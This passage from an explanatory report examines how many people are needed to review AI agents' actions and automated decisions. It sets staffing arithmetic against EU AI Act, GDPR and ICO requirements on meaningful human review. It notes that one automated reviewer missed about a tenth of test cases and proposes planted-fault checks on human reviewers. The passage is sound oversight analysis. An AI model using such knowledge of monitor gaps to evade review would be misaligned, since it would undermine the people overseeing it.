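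OpenAI's automated reviewer refused only 7 of the 10,000 actions. At that rate, the 500 agents would produce 84 refusals a day, and if people reviewed only those, one person could spend almost four minutes on each. Of the arrangements in this section where a person still reviews some of the actions, this one needs the least reviewer time. Its safety would depend almost entirely on the automated reviewer, which missed about a tenth of the artificial cases OpenAI tested it on.

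Many companies seem to rely on people much more than that. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. If the 500 agents stopped after every ten actions, they would stop 12,000 times a day. At four minutes per stop, reviewing them would take about 145 people. Companies that run a few agents can staff this, but the number of reviewers required grows in proportion to the number of agents.

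### What the law asks of reviewers

The EU's AI Act and the guidance from Britain's data regulator both describe what a reviewer must be able to do, but neither sets a maximum caseload or a minimum time per item. That leaves each organisation to work out how many reviewers it needs.

According to *When Human Review Becomes Audit Theater*, the AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and reverse or ignore its output. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't define "support", which could include enough time for review.

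The Act does set one number that affects staffing. If a system identifies people at a distance, for instance from a street camera, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The staffing formula for these systems therefore uses two readers per item.

These duties don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

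A weaker duty, now in force, requires organisations to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly. Until July, they had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. Neither version of the duty covers workload.

Data protection law already affects how much review an organisation needs. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions about people made without meaningful human involvement. Rijo links an €825 million fine for Uber to this rule.

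Britain has its own version of the GDPR, and its Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has explained what it thinks "meaningful" requires. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

- assess the decision while it can still change
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the authority to alter it
- have the training to understand the system and its risks
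- consider the relevant information

The reviewer should do this for every decision, because spot checks would leave some with no human review. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO similarly expects this for every recruitment candidate, not only those with high scores.

An organisation that cuts its escalation rate too far can no longer say that people make the decisions. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 job applications a month and an AI scores them all. Reviewing each one for four minutes takes 667 hours, or about six full-time reviewers. If the employer reviews only the top 5%, it needs less than a third of one reviewer's time, but the other 9,500 applicants receive automated decisions.

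That may be legal, because British law allows automated decisions with significant effects, within limits, if people can challenge them. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* explains that a person can ask for a human to review the decision, and that the review mustn't be a token gesture. If 2% of the applicants asked, and each review took 20 minutes, the employer would need about 67 hours of review a month. Rejected applicants who didn't know they could ask for a review wouldn't get one.

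The ICO's *Human review*, part of its advice for auditing AI systems, comes closest to a rule on caseload. It tells organisations to give reviewers "a manageable caseload" and enough resources to spend appropriate time on their tasks. It also asks for reviewers to have suitable qualifications, adequate training and enough independence to challenge the system. Organisations should log every decision that a reviewer overrides, with the reasons, and could run "mystery shopping" exercises, which give reviewers misleading information to test whether their input is meaningful.

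An inspector could hardly tell from this whether 100 decisions a day is manageable. But a fixed limit would be too generous for some decisions and too strict for others, as with scans. A better rule might require organisations to report their reviewers' mean time per item and the share of planted faults they catch. An employer that gave reviewers eight seconds per decision would then have to show that this was enough time.

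The British advice may still change. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes its guidance on automated decisions as a draft that will inform a legally required code of practice on AI. The law firm Edwin Coe expects the final guidance later in 2026 (*AI and recruitment the ICO is watching*). The ICO has also held a call for evidence on how businesses control AI agents, which closed on 20 November (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). Its director of technology regulation has already said that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".
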